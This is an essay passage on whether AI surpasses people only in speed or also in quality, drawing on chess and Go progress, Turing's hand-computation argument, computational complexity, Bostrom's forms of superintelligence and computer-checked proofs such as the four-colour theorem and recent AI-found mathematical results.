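Progress looks slower if we measure it from the level of a human beginner. In 1997 the best Go program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it a head start of eleven stones. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) estimates that programs took more than thirty years to get from beginner to superhuman level. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives an even longer time for chess, about 49 years. Programs improved faster at some other tasks. AI Impacts (2020) reports that programs that sort photographs by what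 they show took only three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

MIRI's one year and AI Impacts' thirty years are both correct, because they measure progress across different ranges of skill. On a natural reading, MIRI's rule fails for Go, since programs could already play it "at all" in the 1980s. The rule works only if X means beating professionals, and even then it doesn't fit chess very well. Chess programs crossed the human range, from a beginner's rating of about 800 to the record of 2882, at an average of about 42 points a year. At that pace, going from an ordinary grandmaster's 2500 to the record takes nine years.

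It is unclear why the human range is so wide. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had argued that the difference between an average person and Einstein is tiny compared with the difference between a mouse and a chimpanzee, so a steadily improving program should go from average to Einstein's level very quickly. Slate Star Codex found this convincing before considering the chess data, and it discusses several possible explanations. One is that our brains did not evolve for chess, so a bad player may be using only a small part of the brain's power, like a child with an expensive gaming computer who can run only Minecraft and has to build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. Beginners would then play far below what a human brain could do, and a program would have to improve a great deal to get from their level to the champion's.

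This works less well for driving, which relies on what our brains do best. Self-driving cars spent years performing better than the worst human drivers but worse than the best. Perhaps they were better than any human at some parts of the task, such as reacting quickly, and worse than people at others, such as coping with ice, and the average happened to fall within the human range. Slate Star Codex calls it surprising that the average would land there so often. A reader suggested that we only hold contests between people and machines where both have a chance, so nobody organises one for compiling spreadsheets. If this is right, the record overrepresents tasks where machines were slow to overtake us, because tasks like arithmetic, where they did so almost at once, never became contests worth tracking.

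A reader objected to MIRI's sentence as soon as people began discussing the essay online. The reader called it false for chess, Go, mathematics, essay writing, computer code and even recognising dogs in photographs, and thought that Go fitted only with a cherry-picked definition of the task. A defender of the essay conceded that the wording was hyperbolic and suggested saying instead that once AI can compete with human professionals at a task, people usually can no longer compete within a few years. The critic found this reasonable.

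The defender still held the underlying idea. Suppose a company needs someone to pick out photographs of dogs with an error rate below 10 per cent, and skilled people have a rate of about 5 per cent. The programs of 2012 weren't good enough, so for this purpose they couldn't do the task at all. Programs met the standard a few years later, and from then on they were also faster and cheaper than people and never got tired. This is a good defence of a weaker claim. The program becomes much faster than people at once, but it may take years to become much better, and for some tasks quality matters most.

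The example also comes from a narrow task, while MIRI's conclusion is about broad ones. The defender said that essay writing is not narrow, and at the time of the exchange he thought programs were still comparable to people at it after about five years. Original science and engineering look more like writing essays than spotting dogs. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score under the standard harness rose from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in six months. This supports MIRI's side, but it shows only how quickly programs can approach human level, not how quickly they surpass it.

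Some people in this exchange cared most about how many years would separate programs about as capable as people from vastly superior ones. If there are several, researchers can study the earlier programs, put them to work on safety problems and learn what goes wrong while mistakes are still survivable. One participant thought a three-year window would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. Another replied that a longer wait doesn't remove the main difficulty, and compared it to raising a dragon in a city, where years of experience with a small dragon might not tell you how to handle one that can burn the city down. That is a fair warning against relying on the early years, but they still have some value, and an argument that ignores them will persuade fewer of the people who think they matter.

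## Is doing a task faster different from doing what people cannot do?

The best argument that programs are only faster than people comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing, who described a general-purpose computer before anyone had built one. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) modelled his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper. If the machine only does what such a person does, the person should be able to do everything the machine does, given enough time.

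### Working through a program by hand

A paper tape runs through Turing's machine. Each square is blank or holds one symbol, and the machine reads one square at a time. It is always in one of a finite number of conditions, which correspond to the person's states of mind. The condition and the symbol determine the next step. The machine may write or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change its condition. Turing's first example has four conditions and prints 0 and 1 alternately forever. In the first condition it prints a 0 and moves right, in the second it only moves right, in the third it prints a 1 and moves right, and in the fourth it moves right and goes back to the first condition.

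Turing limited the number of conditions because human memory is limited. People make up for this by writing rough notes, and the machine does the same on its tape. He also described a universal machine, which reads a description of any other machine from its tape and then does what that machine would do. Nearly all modern computers are universal in this sense, except that their memory is finite.

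The argument that computers are only faster then has four steps:

1. Every computer program breaks down into steps as simple as those of Turing's machine.
2. A person can carry out each of these steps with pencil and paper.
3. A person with enough time, paper and care can therefore carry out the whole program and get the same result.
4. So computers can't do anything that people can't do.

Turing argued that a machine could do anything a person does by following fixed rules. The second step is the converse, that a person can do anything the machine does, and it is easier to show. As Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) points out, a program for Turing's machine is a list of exact instructions, and a person can follow them without any insight or ingenuity. This is true of language models too. Nobody can state the rules by which a language model writes a good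 letter, but the computer running it mostly multiplies and adds numbers, which a person can also do.

The physicist David Deutsch defends a stronger claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), that people can in principle understand anything that any mind can understand. Understanding takes more than following instructions, since a person could work through every step of a chess program without learning why its moves are good. In his view, a being that can create new explanations can create any explanation, so another mind could surpass people only in speed and memory, and people can add to both with tools.

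### Enough time, paper and care

The first three steps of the argument are sound, but the third assumes unlimited time. A laptop can easily carry out a billion steps a second, or 3.6 trillion in an hour. A person who took five seconds over each step would need about 570,000 years to do the same work without sleeping, or 2.5 million years at 2,000 working hours a year. If a language model needs 20 billion additions and multiplications to produce each word, a person doing them by hand at the same pace, day and night, would take about 3,200 years to produce the first word.

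Let Q(b, x, t) again be the quality that a person b reaches on task x in time t. Turing's argument shows that for any result of quality q that a program can compute, there is some time t at which Q(b, x, t) ≥ q. But the result is out of practical reach if every such t exceeds T, the longest time available. If the shortest such t is 2.5 million years and T is a 40-year career, a person could do the task in principle but not in practice. People who disagree about whether a person could do a task are often using "could" in these two different senses.

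Adding people speeds up only some tasks. If 62,500 people could divide the hour's computation evenly, they would finish in 40 years. Often they can't divide it, because each step depends on the result of the previous one. Kathleen McNulty, who calculated shell trajectories before the ENIAC, needed a shell's position at one instant before she could work out its position a tenth of a second later.

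Care is also limited. Suppose a person makes one slip in every 10,000 steps, which would be very good work. The chance of getting through a million steps without a slip is

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−100),

or about 4 in 10^44. The computer in the example does a million steps in a thousandth of a second.

In the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace's notes for a reading group on Nick Bostrom's book, one reader suggested organising the work so that it resists errors. For example, the person could do every step three times and go with the majority. A step would then fail only if at least two of the three attempts went wrong, which happens about three times in 100 million if the slips are independent. The chance of completing a million steps correctly is then about 97 per cent. For the full 3.6 trillion steps, three attempts are not enough, but seven are, and they increase the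 time from 570,000 years to 4 million. People can therefore be more accurate if they take more time, as McNulty did when she stopped every four lines to check her arithmetic. But repetition does not help somebody who believes that 7 × 8 is 54, because they will make the same mistake in all seven attempts. Another reader, who had once worked through a Turing machine by hand for a class, thought that even a massive team of people would struggle with the task.

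A deadline can make all this extra time useless. A program might take ten million steps to decide whether a car needs to brake. A computer would finish them in a hundredth of a second, but a person working by hand would take 19 months. The person may well get the right answer, but too late to prevent a crash. Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes two computer scientists who similarly remark that there is little point in spending a week computing tomorrow's weather.

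Paper is also a poor replacement for memory inside the head. Bostrom notes that people can keep only four or five items in mind at once. Grace replies that a sheet of paper already extends this, though it could be better integrated with our thinking. Paper works well for long multiplication, where we always know which line to look at next, but less well when we don't know which two facts belong together. Suppose a scientist has 1,000 pages of notes, and two of them, read side by side, would solve her problem. Trying all 499,500 pairs at a minute each would take her four years of full-time work. If the solution needed three pages, trying every set of three at the same rate would take almost 1,400 years. She would do much better to guess which pages are relevant, but that relies on insight, which Turing's argument was supposed not to require.

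Gwern illustrates the general objection with an ant. An ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years could perhaps understand human civilisation, but no such ant will ever exist. Even if it did, the understanding would be in the notebooks and not in the ant, and it is unclear how the ant would know how to use them. Deutsch could answer that ants don't create explanations and people do, so the comparison is unfair to us. He could add that people don't need notebooks when they have computers, but then we are comparing the program with a person who has tools.

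### What does a million-fold speed-up buy?

Speed helps a lot in all these examples, but for many other problems even a large increase in speed achieves surprisingly little, because the work required grows much faster than the size of the problem.

Suppose a problem of size n takes f(n) steps to solve. A computer that becomes k times as fast can do k times as many steps in the same time, so if the largest problem it could handle before was of size n, it can now handle one of size m, where f(m) = k × f(n). The table shows what happens when a computer that could do a billion steps in the time available becomes a million times as fast.

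| Number of steps | Example | Largest n before | Largest n after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | adding up n numbers | 1 billion | 1,000 trillion | a million times larger |
| n² | comparing every pair among n items | about 32,000 | about 32 million | a thousand times larger |
| 2^n | trying every combination of n yes-or-no choices | about 30 | about 50 | larger by 20 |

Each additional yes-or-no choice doubles the number of combinations to check. A million is about 2^20, so a computer that is a million times faster can handle only about 20 more choices in the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from logic, the truth-table test, which shows whether a formula is true whatever the facts are by going through every way its basic statements could be true or false. A person who checks a line of the table every five seconds gets through 720 lines in an hour,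 enough for nine basic statements. A computer that checks a billion lines a second is five billion times as fast, but in an hour it can handle only 41 statements.

This helps explain why machines beat us much more easily at multiplication than at chess. In *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* (Newman, 2025), the software developer Steve Newman writes that a cheap phone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime. The school method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so two n-digit numbers take about n² small multiplications. Ignoring the additions, a person who takes five seconds for each small multiplication could multiply two 26-digit numbers in an hour. A computer that does a billion a second could multiply two 1.9-million-digit numbers in the same time.

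In chess, by contrast, a player has about 35 options at each turn, so looking d moves ahead (counting both sides' moves) means examining 35^d possibilities. A million-fold speed-up lets a program look just under four moves further. At Deep Blue's speed, an exhaustive search would have looked only between five and six moves further than a player who considered one move a second. A grandmaster can make up much of that difference by quickly recognizing that most moves are bad.

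Newman thinks chess suits our brains fairly well because it depends partly on recognising patterns, whereas evolution did not prepare us for long multiplication. Deep Blue needed 480 specially designed chips, while Stockfish is much stronger and runs on a laptop. Newman credits this partly to neural networks, which added something like a grandmaster's judgement to the program's speed. He writes that chess programs still "can't compress a lifetime's work into a single second."

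He is right if we compare how much work each side does in a given time. But if we give people more time, chess looks more hopeless for them than multiplication. Anyone patient enough can finish the multiplication and get the same answer as the phone. Magnus Carlsen could think about a move for a week and would probably still play worse than Stockfish.

### Do hard problems limit what machines can do?

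Some writers conclude from the last row of the table that even very powerful AI will be only slightly better than people at anything difficult. They argue that most interesting problems are like the truth table, so more computing power will make only slightly larger problems solvable and bring little practical benefit. Ramez Naam gives the example of chemistry, where simulating molecules accurately is still hard even though a dollar now buys trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s. He applies the same reasoning to AI that designs AI. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design an AI only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team, and so only about 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

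Gwern finds this puzzling, since the AI could copy itself and get 100 per cent. His main reply, however, is that results about hard problems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, which we rarely need. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a famously hard problem of this kind. Yet by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the best possible one, a difference too small to matter to a delivery company.

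Engineers can also often change the problem. If a robot can't find its way around a warehouse as well as a worker does, it can follow barcodes on the floor instead. And two solvers can face the same limit while one is far better than the other. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist whom Gwern quotes, says that machines could surpass us without solving every hard problem quickly, as long as their imperfect rules of thumb were better than ours.

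Small advantages can also have large effects. If one chess player wins 94 per cent of games against another, she wins 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Gwern suggests that success in science may depend on several qualities multiplied together, such as motivation, intelligence and creativity. If there were ten such qualities, someone 10 per cent better at each would produce about 2.6 times as much (1.1^10).

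Predicting the future has a similar limit. Small errors grow as forecasters look further ahead, so each additional day can require far more measurements and computing. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) accepts this but argues that people may be far from the limit. In a forecasting project led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the best participants predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away. They had no special expertise in most of the subjects and presumably did not think three times as fast. Among other differences, they considered more of the factors that could make a prediction come true or fail.

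These mathematical results show that no machine can do everything, but they don't show that people are close to the best possible performance, and Gwern's replies don't show that we are far from it. We have to find out how close we are separately for each kind of task, as chess players did.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that Grace's group was reading, Bostrom distinguishes three ways in which a mind could be far beyond ours.

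A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom thinks such a mind is possible partly because electronic components are about ten million times faster than neurons. If it thought a million times as fast as we do, waiting a minute for somebody's reply would be like waiting almost two years. It would get through a lifetime of reading in under an hour. But some kinds of work wouldn't speed up nearly as much. One of Grace's readers observed that a farmer who was ten times quicker would still get only one summer a year. Another pointed out that finding out what a drug does to people over ten years takes ten years.

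A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds working together. It is good at tasks that divide into parts, like the firing-table calculations that two hundred human computers did. Bostrom requires it to perform far better than any existing organisation, which rules out the companies and democracies that Glen Weyl counts as superintelligent. Grace finds this requirement strange, because if something special happens once an AI reaches a certain level of intelligence, she argues, something similar should happen when an organisation reaches it.

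Grace also suspects that a fast mind can do nearly everything that a comparable group can. Someone who thinks and reads ten times as fast finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one would. Group members also spend time communicating. Groups benefit from people who know different things and approach a problem differently, but a single fast mind could try those approaches one after another.

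It is also unclear how much science would gain from more minds. Bostrom imagines a planet with enough people to include 700,000 geniuses like Newton or Einstein, and expects new ideas to appear there very quickly. A reader of Grace's notes objected that, by his own count, important advances per scientist fell at least a thousandfold between 1800 and 2000. He blamed poor organisation, but a physicist replied that the easy discoveries are gone. The first experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, were fairly simple and won a Nobel Prize, while each of the physicist's own had to be much more complicated than the last. Neither presented evidence that could distinguish between the two explanations, but under either one, a thousand times as many scientists would make far fewer than a thousand times as many discoveries.

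A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster at the things we can do. Bostrom explains the idea by comparing people with other animals, and most people with those who lack one particular ability, such as otherwise healthy people who can't recognise a simple tune. They hear the tune as fast as everybody else, and playing it again doesn't help. All of us may lack other abilities in the same way. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests one example, a part of the mind that would handle computer code as effortlessly as our brains handle what we see.

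Bostrom says the three forms differ in *direct reach*, or what each can do itself, because a group is better at a task with many separate parts and a fast mind is better at a long chain of steps. But he thinks their *indirect reach* is the same, since each could in time build the other two. For example, a fast mind could spend the equivalent of thousands of years designing a better mind, and a better mind could invent faster hardware.

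Indirect reach, however, is a very generous standard. If people can build any one of the three forms of superintelligence, they already have the same indirect reach as a superintelligence, just as Turing's patient calculator can already do anything that a computer can. Someone who has to solve a problem by a deadline needs to know about direct reach.

### Would a faster dog prove theorems?

If quality were only a matter of speed, Bostrom would need just two forms of superintelligence. He mentions in a note that a person could solve any problem a computer can by very slowly carrying out the steps of a Turing machine. Grace asks whether a quality superintelligence would then be just a very fast one.

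In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge called a mind like ours that merely ran faster "weakly" superhuman, and he thought "strong" superhumanity would be profoundly different. To show the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight.

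A dog that thought a million times faster would live through a million years of thought in one year. It would probably be extremely good at catching balls, but it is hard to see how it would ever prove a theorem. The hundreds of millions of dogs in the world together live through more years in one year than the fast dog would in a century, and none of them has begun to do geometry. This is only partial evidence, because separate dogs can't pool what they learn, whereas the fast dog would have a single memory. But more time to think would not make a dog start writing things down or wondering why a rule holds.

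Carrying out a procedure requires only time and care, but finding the right one is a different task, so the Turing argument doesn't show that a dog could prove theorems on its own. Perhaps a very patient trainer could teach it to carry out the steps of a theorem-proving machine, but somebody else would have supplied the program. A reader of Grace's notes made the same point about a monkey with an unimaginably fast computer. The monkey might know that it wanted unlimited bananas but would have no idea how to use the computer to get them.

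Speed can replace insight here only if the searcher tries one procedure after another. If the shortest program that does the job is 1,000 binary digits long, there are 2^1000 programs of that length, or about 10^301. This is the case in the last row of the table, where a searcher who becomes a million times as fast can cover programs only 20 digits longer. So quality does reduce to speed in principle, but in practice speed can replace only a little of it.

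Trial and error sometimes works much better than this. Vinge compares human thought with natural selection, which tests new designs by letting animals live or die. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster by asking "what if?" in their heads. Natural selection has no insight, yet it could produce people because it never had to find a whole brain in one attempt. A slightly better eye or brain was already useful, so each improvement could spread and become the starting point for the next. Speed can therefore improve the quality of results when partial successes count, though natural selection needed billions of years. It helps very little with problems like guessing a password, where nothing works until everything is right.

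A beginner who thought faster would not immediately become an expert. According to *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, beginners tend to reason carefully through the options and often still choose badly, because they don't know what is relevant. An experienced firefighter usually recognises the kind of fire and knows at once what to do. Beginners need practice with quick, clear feedback to learn this, and thinking faster speeds up that practice only where results come quickly. A faster mind could play a million games of chess against itself in an afternoon, but it would have to wait as long as anyone else to find out whether a forecast for next year was right.

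A rough way to tell greater speed from a better method is to check whether the advantage grows with the size of the task. Suppose two clerks sort cards by a simple method that takes about n² steps for n cards. If one works twice as fast, she finishes in half the time whether she has a hundred cards or a million. If she instead works at the same speed as the other clerk but uses a method that takes about n × log₂ n steps, she is about 100 times faster with a thousand cards and 50,000 times faster with a million. An observer who timed them on only one pile could not tell which kind of advantage she had.

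None of this refutes Deutsch, who doesn't claim that dogs can understand everything. He could agree that people differ from dogs in quality and still say that nothing surpasses people in the same way, because we can learn new methods once somebody has found them. This argument has some merit. Turing needed great originality to invent his machine, but a student can learn how it works in an afternoon, while a dog could never learn it with any amount of teaching. A superintelligence might likewise be able to explain its discoveries to us.

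This would work only if the explanation were short enough. Some proofs, such as that of the four-colour theorem about colouring maps, already have more cases than anyone could check by hand. Deutsch may be right that people could understand any explanation, but no single person will ever understand one that takes 200 years to read.

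## What have computers done that no person could have done unaided?

The claim that a computer has done what no person could do may mean only that nobody had done it before. That is true of every discovery, so it doesn't show that people were incapable of it. A stronger claim is that nobody could have done it in the time available, which puts the result out of practical reach. Sometimes people mean instead that nobody can check the result without a computer.

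Finding an answer can take far longer than checking it. A combination lock with a ten-digit code has ten billion possibilities, and a person who tried one every five seconds would need almost 1,600 years to try them all. Anyone who already has the right code can check it in five seconds. Some computer proofs would take a person more than a lifetime even to check.

### The four-colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed that four colours were enough for a map of the English counties in which no two counties sharing a border had the same colour. He wondered whether four were enough for every map. Mathematicians tried for more than a century to prove that they were. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer.

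There are infinitely many maps, so nobody can test them one at a time. Appel and Haken instead supposed that some maps need five colours, and showed that the smallest of these, the one with the fewest countries, can't exist. A simple case shows how the argument works. If this smallest map had a country with only three neighbours, we could shrink that country until it disappeared. The remaining map would be smaller, so four colours would be enough for it. When we put the country back, its neighbours would use at most three colours, which would leave one for it. Four colours would then be enough for the original map too, so the smallest map that needs five can't have a country with three neighbours.

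Appel and Haken needed a list of such patterns, or *configurations*. Every candidate for the smallest five-colour map had to contain at least one of them, and each configuration had to be removable by an argument like the one above. To make sure the list covered every candidate, they gave each country a score of 6 minus its number of neighbours. If exactly three countries meet at every corner, and the region outside the map counts as a country, the scores add up to 12. They then moved parts of the scores between nearby countries according to hundreds of rules. This didn't change the total, so some country must still have a positive score, and they listed every arrangement in which this could happen.

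The list had nearly 2,000 configurations, which they later cut to fewer than 1,500. People did much of the work on the list by hand, but removing the configurations took about 1,200 hours of computer time. The largest ones had a ring of 14 countries around them. Such a ring can be coloured in 199,291 ways, even if colourings that differ only by swapping colours count as one. A person who spent five seconds on each would need seven 40-hour weeks for a single configuration.

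Noah Smith, in the essay that Asia Times republished, counts this as a mental task that people couldn't do. He is right about one person, but a large group could perhaps have divided up the configurations, since each can be handled separately. People had already done the step that required originality, turning a question about infinitely many maps into a finite list.

### Is it a proof if nobody can read it?

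The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that the theorem had changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Traditionally, a proof was *surveyable*, meaning a mathematician could check every step. Nobody could do this with Appel and Haken's proof. At a crucial point, readers had to accept the result of a computer program. Computers break down and programs contain mistakes, so belief in the theorem rested partly on evidence about a machine, as belief in a physical measurement does.

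Tymoczko did not doubt that the theorem was true. He illustrated his worry with a story about Martians whose greatest mathematician, Simon, produced proofs that the others could follow at first. When his proofs later became too long for them to follow, they trusted him enough to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought that "the computer says" was the same kind of step.

Several philosophers replied the following year. Paul Teller said that reading through a proof is how we check it, not part of what makes it a proof. A valid argument remains valid even when it is too long for us to read. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that mathematicians had always relied on calculations, and that we also trust a person's long calculation because of our experience of how reliable such calculations are. The classification of finite simple groups, a famous result in algebra,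 supports them. Its original proof filled thousands of pages in hundreds of papers by many authors, and probably nobody had read all of it.

Teller is right about what a proof is, but that doesn't refute Tymoczko's main point, which was about how we know we have one. If our only reason for believing a step is that a program produced it, we need to know how far to trust the program.

In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler proof of the four colour theorem, with 633 configurations, which still needed a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research, who had worked with Benjamin Werner, completed a version in Coq, a system for writing proofs so that a small program can check every step. People no longer had to trust programs written for this one theorem, because they could rely on a single checker that mathematicians and computer scientists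 also used for many other proofs. The theorem still has no proof that a person can read from beginning to end, but there are now far fewer places where an error could go unnoticed.

### Computations that nobody can follow

In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not know everything about it that matters for trusting its result. A payroll program is opaque to a clerk on her first day, but she could learn how it works. Humphreys calls a process *essentially* opaque if human limits make it impossible for anyone ever to know all of this. A large weather simulation is a good candidate, since nobody could live long enough to follow all its steps.

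We constantly depend on things we can't follow, including other people's brains, but we usually have some other way to test them. A forecaster doesn't need to follow the simulation's arithmetic, because she can compare many forecasts with the weather that came afterwards. Opacity does the most harm where no such test exists or where it comes too late.

People wrote the equations behind a weather simulation and understand what they mean. Smith suggests in his newsletter Noahpinion that there may also be "cloud laws", regularities that a machine can use but that are too complicated for a person to grasp or explain. In his example, language, researchers spent decades looking for simple laws of how people communicate and made little progress, and then language models learned to write like people without anyone finding such laws. Smith wonders whether economics or the behaviour of plasma might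 work the same way. If he is right, people would be unable to understand the pattern itself, as well as the steps of the calculation.

### Two hundred million proteins

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, has predicted protein structures on a scale that laboratories could not match. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and the chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists usually find the shape by firing X-rays at crystals of the protein or by freezing it and imaging it with an electron microscope, and a single structure can take months or years. By 2022 laboratories had put about 190,000 structures into the Protein Data Bank, a shared archive that opened in 1971. That July, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute released AlphaFold's predictions for more than 200 million proteins. At a rate of 14,000 new structures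 a year, laboratories would need over 14,000 years to produce as many.

This comparison makes AlphaFold look better than it is, because predictions are less reliable than measurements. The program gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. When DeepMind and its partners published predictions for nearly all human proteins in 2021, 58 per cent of the amino acids had a score that they counted as confident, and 36 per cent had a very high one. Some of the rest belong to stretches of protein that have no fixed shape, so no single prediction could be right. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with experimental data and found substantial errors even in the most confident parts, about 10 per cent of which were affected. The predictions in the 2022 release also left out the other molecules that attach to a protein, and they usually gave only one shape for proteins that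 switch between several.

A good laboratory may well determine the structure of any one protein more accurately than AlphaFold, but nobody would fund enough laboratories to do it for 200 million proteins. People can check any prediction that matters to them by experiment, though never the whole collection. AlphaFold's speed also depends on decades of slow work by people, because it learned from the structures in the archive.

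### A counterexample that fits in one post

The most discussed examples now come from mathematics. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the 1939 Jacobian conjecture is false. He had found a counterexample with the company's model Claude Fable. The counterexample is short enough for a single post on X, as Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* notes.

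The conjecture is about maps, which are rules that turn one list of numbers into another, that use only addition and multiplication. The *Jacobian determinant* measures how much a map stretches space near each point. If it is never zero, different inputs that are close enough together give different outputs. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map can be undone completely, so no two inputs give the same output, however far apart. A spiral ramp in a car park shows how nearby points can have different outputs while distant points share one. Two cars one behind the other are at different places on the floor plan, but a car directly above another is at the same place.

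Alpöge's map turns three numbers x, y and z into three others:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. At x = 0, y = 0 and z = −1/4, almost every term is zero, and the output is (−1/4, 0, 0). The input x = 1, y = −3/2 and z = 13/2 gives the same output. Here xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy = −1/2 and 4 + 3xy = −1/2. The first line gives −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second gives −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The point (−1, 3/2, 13/2) also gives this output. Since three different inputs have the same output, nobody can work back from the output to the input.

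A patient student can check all this by hand, including the determinant. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London says in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) that somebody had verified the counterexample in Lean, a proof-checking language, before he woke up the next morning. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) checks it separately in another system, Isabelle, and extends it to every dimension above three by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. The two-dimensional case is still open.

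Finding the map was much harder than checking it. Terence Tao explains why in a blog post, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026). The map has degree seven, so its determinant could contain terms up to degree 18, and all of them except the constant must cancel. That makes 1,329 conditions (the post mistakenly says 1,299), but a degree-seven map has only 360 coefficients to adjust. Tao concludes that a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find a counterexample.

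Nobody had found the construction in 87 years, which is some evidence that it was out of practical reach for people. But within two days of the announcement, Tao had an explanation that used school algebra and some geometry. A typical cubic polynomial in two variables is a product of three linear factors, so there are three ways to split it into one linear factor and one quadratic. This is why three inputs share an output. Akhil Mathew, the mathematician who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, complained to Roytburg that people could check the result but not explain it. Tao supplied most of the explanation, although he still had no fully satisfying account of one step. Since the ideas are familiar, a person could plausibly have thought of the construction. Of the three claims, the result clearly fits only the weakest, that nobody had done it before.

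### Did ten thousand agents do something new?

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a much larger result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. Mathematicians wanted to know whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The question is one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI's proof shows that the speed can become infinite even if the fluid starts at rest and only a smooth outside force pushes it. The official statement of the problem allows such a force.

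A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the company launched the first agents. Another model then took 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean. If all 10,000 agents had worked for the whole 88 hours, they would have worked 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. We can't treat an agent's hour as equal to a mathematician's, but given this total, we should probably compare the agents with a whole research field rather than a single mathematician.

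The agents also started from what people had done. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa with the strategy. They combined an infinite series of well-behaved layers into a solution whose speed becomes infinite. The outside force in each layer was smooth, but the prize requires the combined force to be smooth too, and they had not achieved that. Martínez-Zoroa told the magazine that it would have been nice to do this themselves. Perhaps they would have managed it within a few years, in which case the agents were faster, but there is now no way to test that.

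Critics objected to the method, and a Wired writer quoted in The Week's *Proof* says OpenAI "approached the proof with brute force". The company did use an enormous amount of computing, but it could not have tried every possible proof, just as Deep Blue could not have looked at every line of play. The agents pursued different approaches, and OpenAI's staff passed the most useful ideas from one group to another.

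The result has been harder to check than the Jacobian counterexample. Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that it would not hurry its review, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not correspond to the proof in OpenAI's paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen nevertheless thinks the code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, Lean has checked a different proof from the one in the paper. A mistake in the paper would not affect the theorem, but people who use the paper to understand the theorem can't rely on the Lean check.

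### Seventeen million lines

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November is the best example so far of a result that no person can check unaided. The hypothesis is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how far the prime numbers can stray from their expected frequency. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note, but no ordinary proof. At a minute a line, one person would need 142 years of full-time work to read the code. A team of 142 could read it in a year, but each member would see only a small part.

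The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result the next day. (Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.) Their statement covers four things:

1. Experts had already examined how Mathlib states the hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib.
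4. Several proof checkers, some written by outsiders in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

People could do the first of these by reading, because the statement of a theorem is short even when its proof is long. This matters because a checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. The last is a better answer to Tymoczko than anyone could give in 1979, because a bug that lets a false step through one checker is unlikely to appear in another written separately by someone else. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

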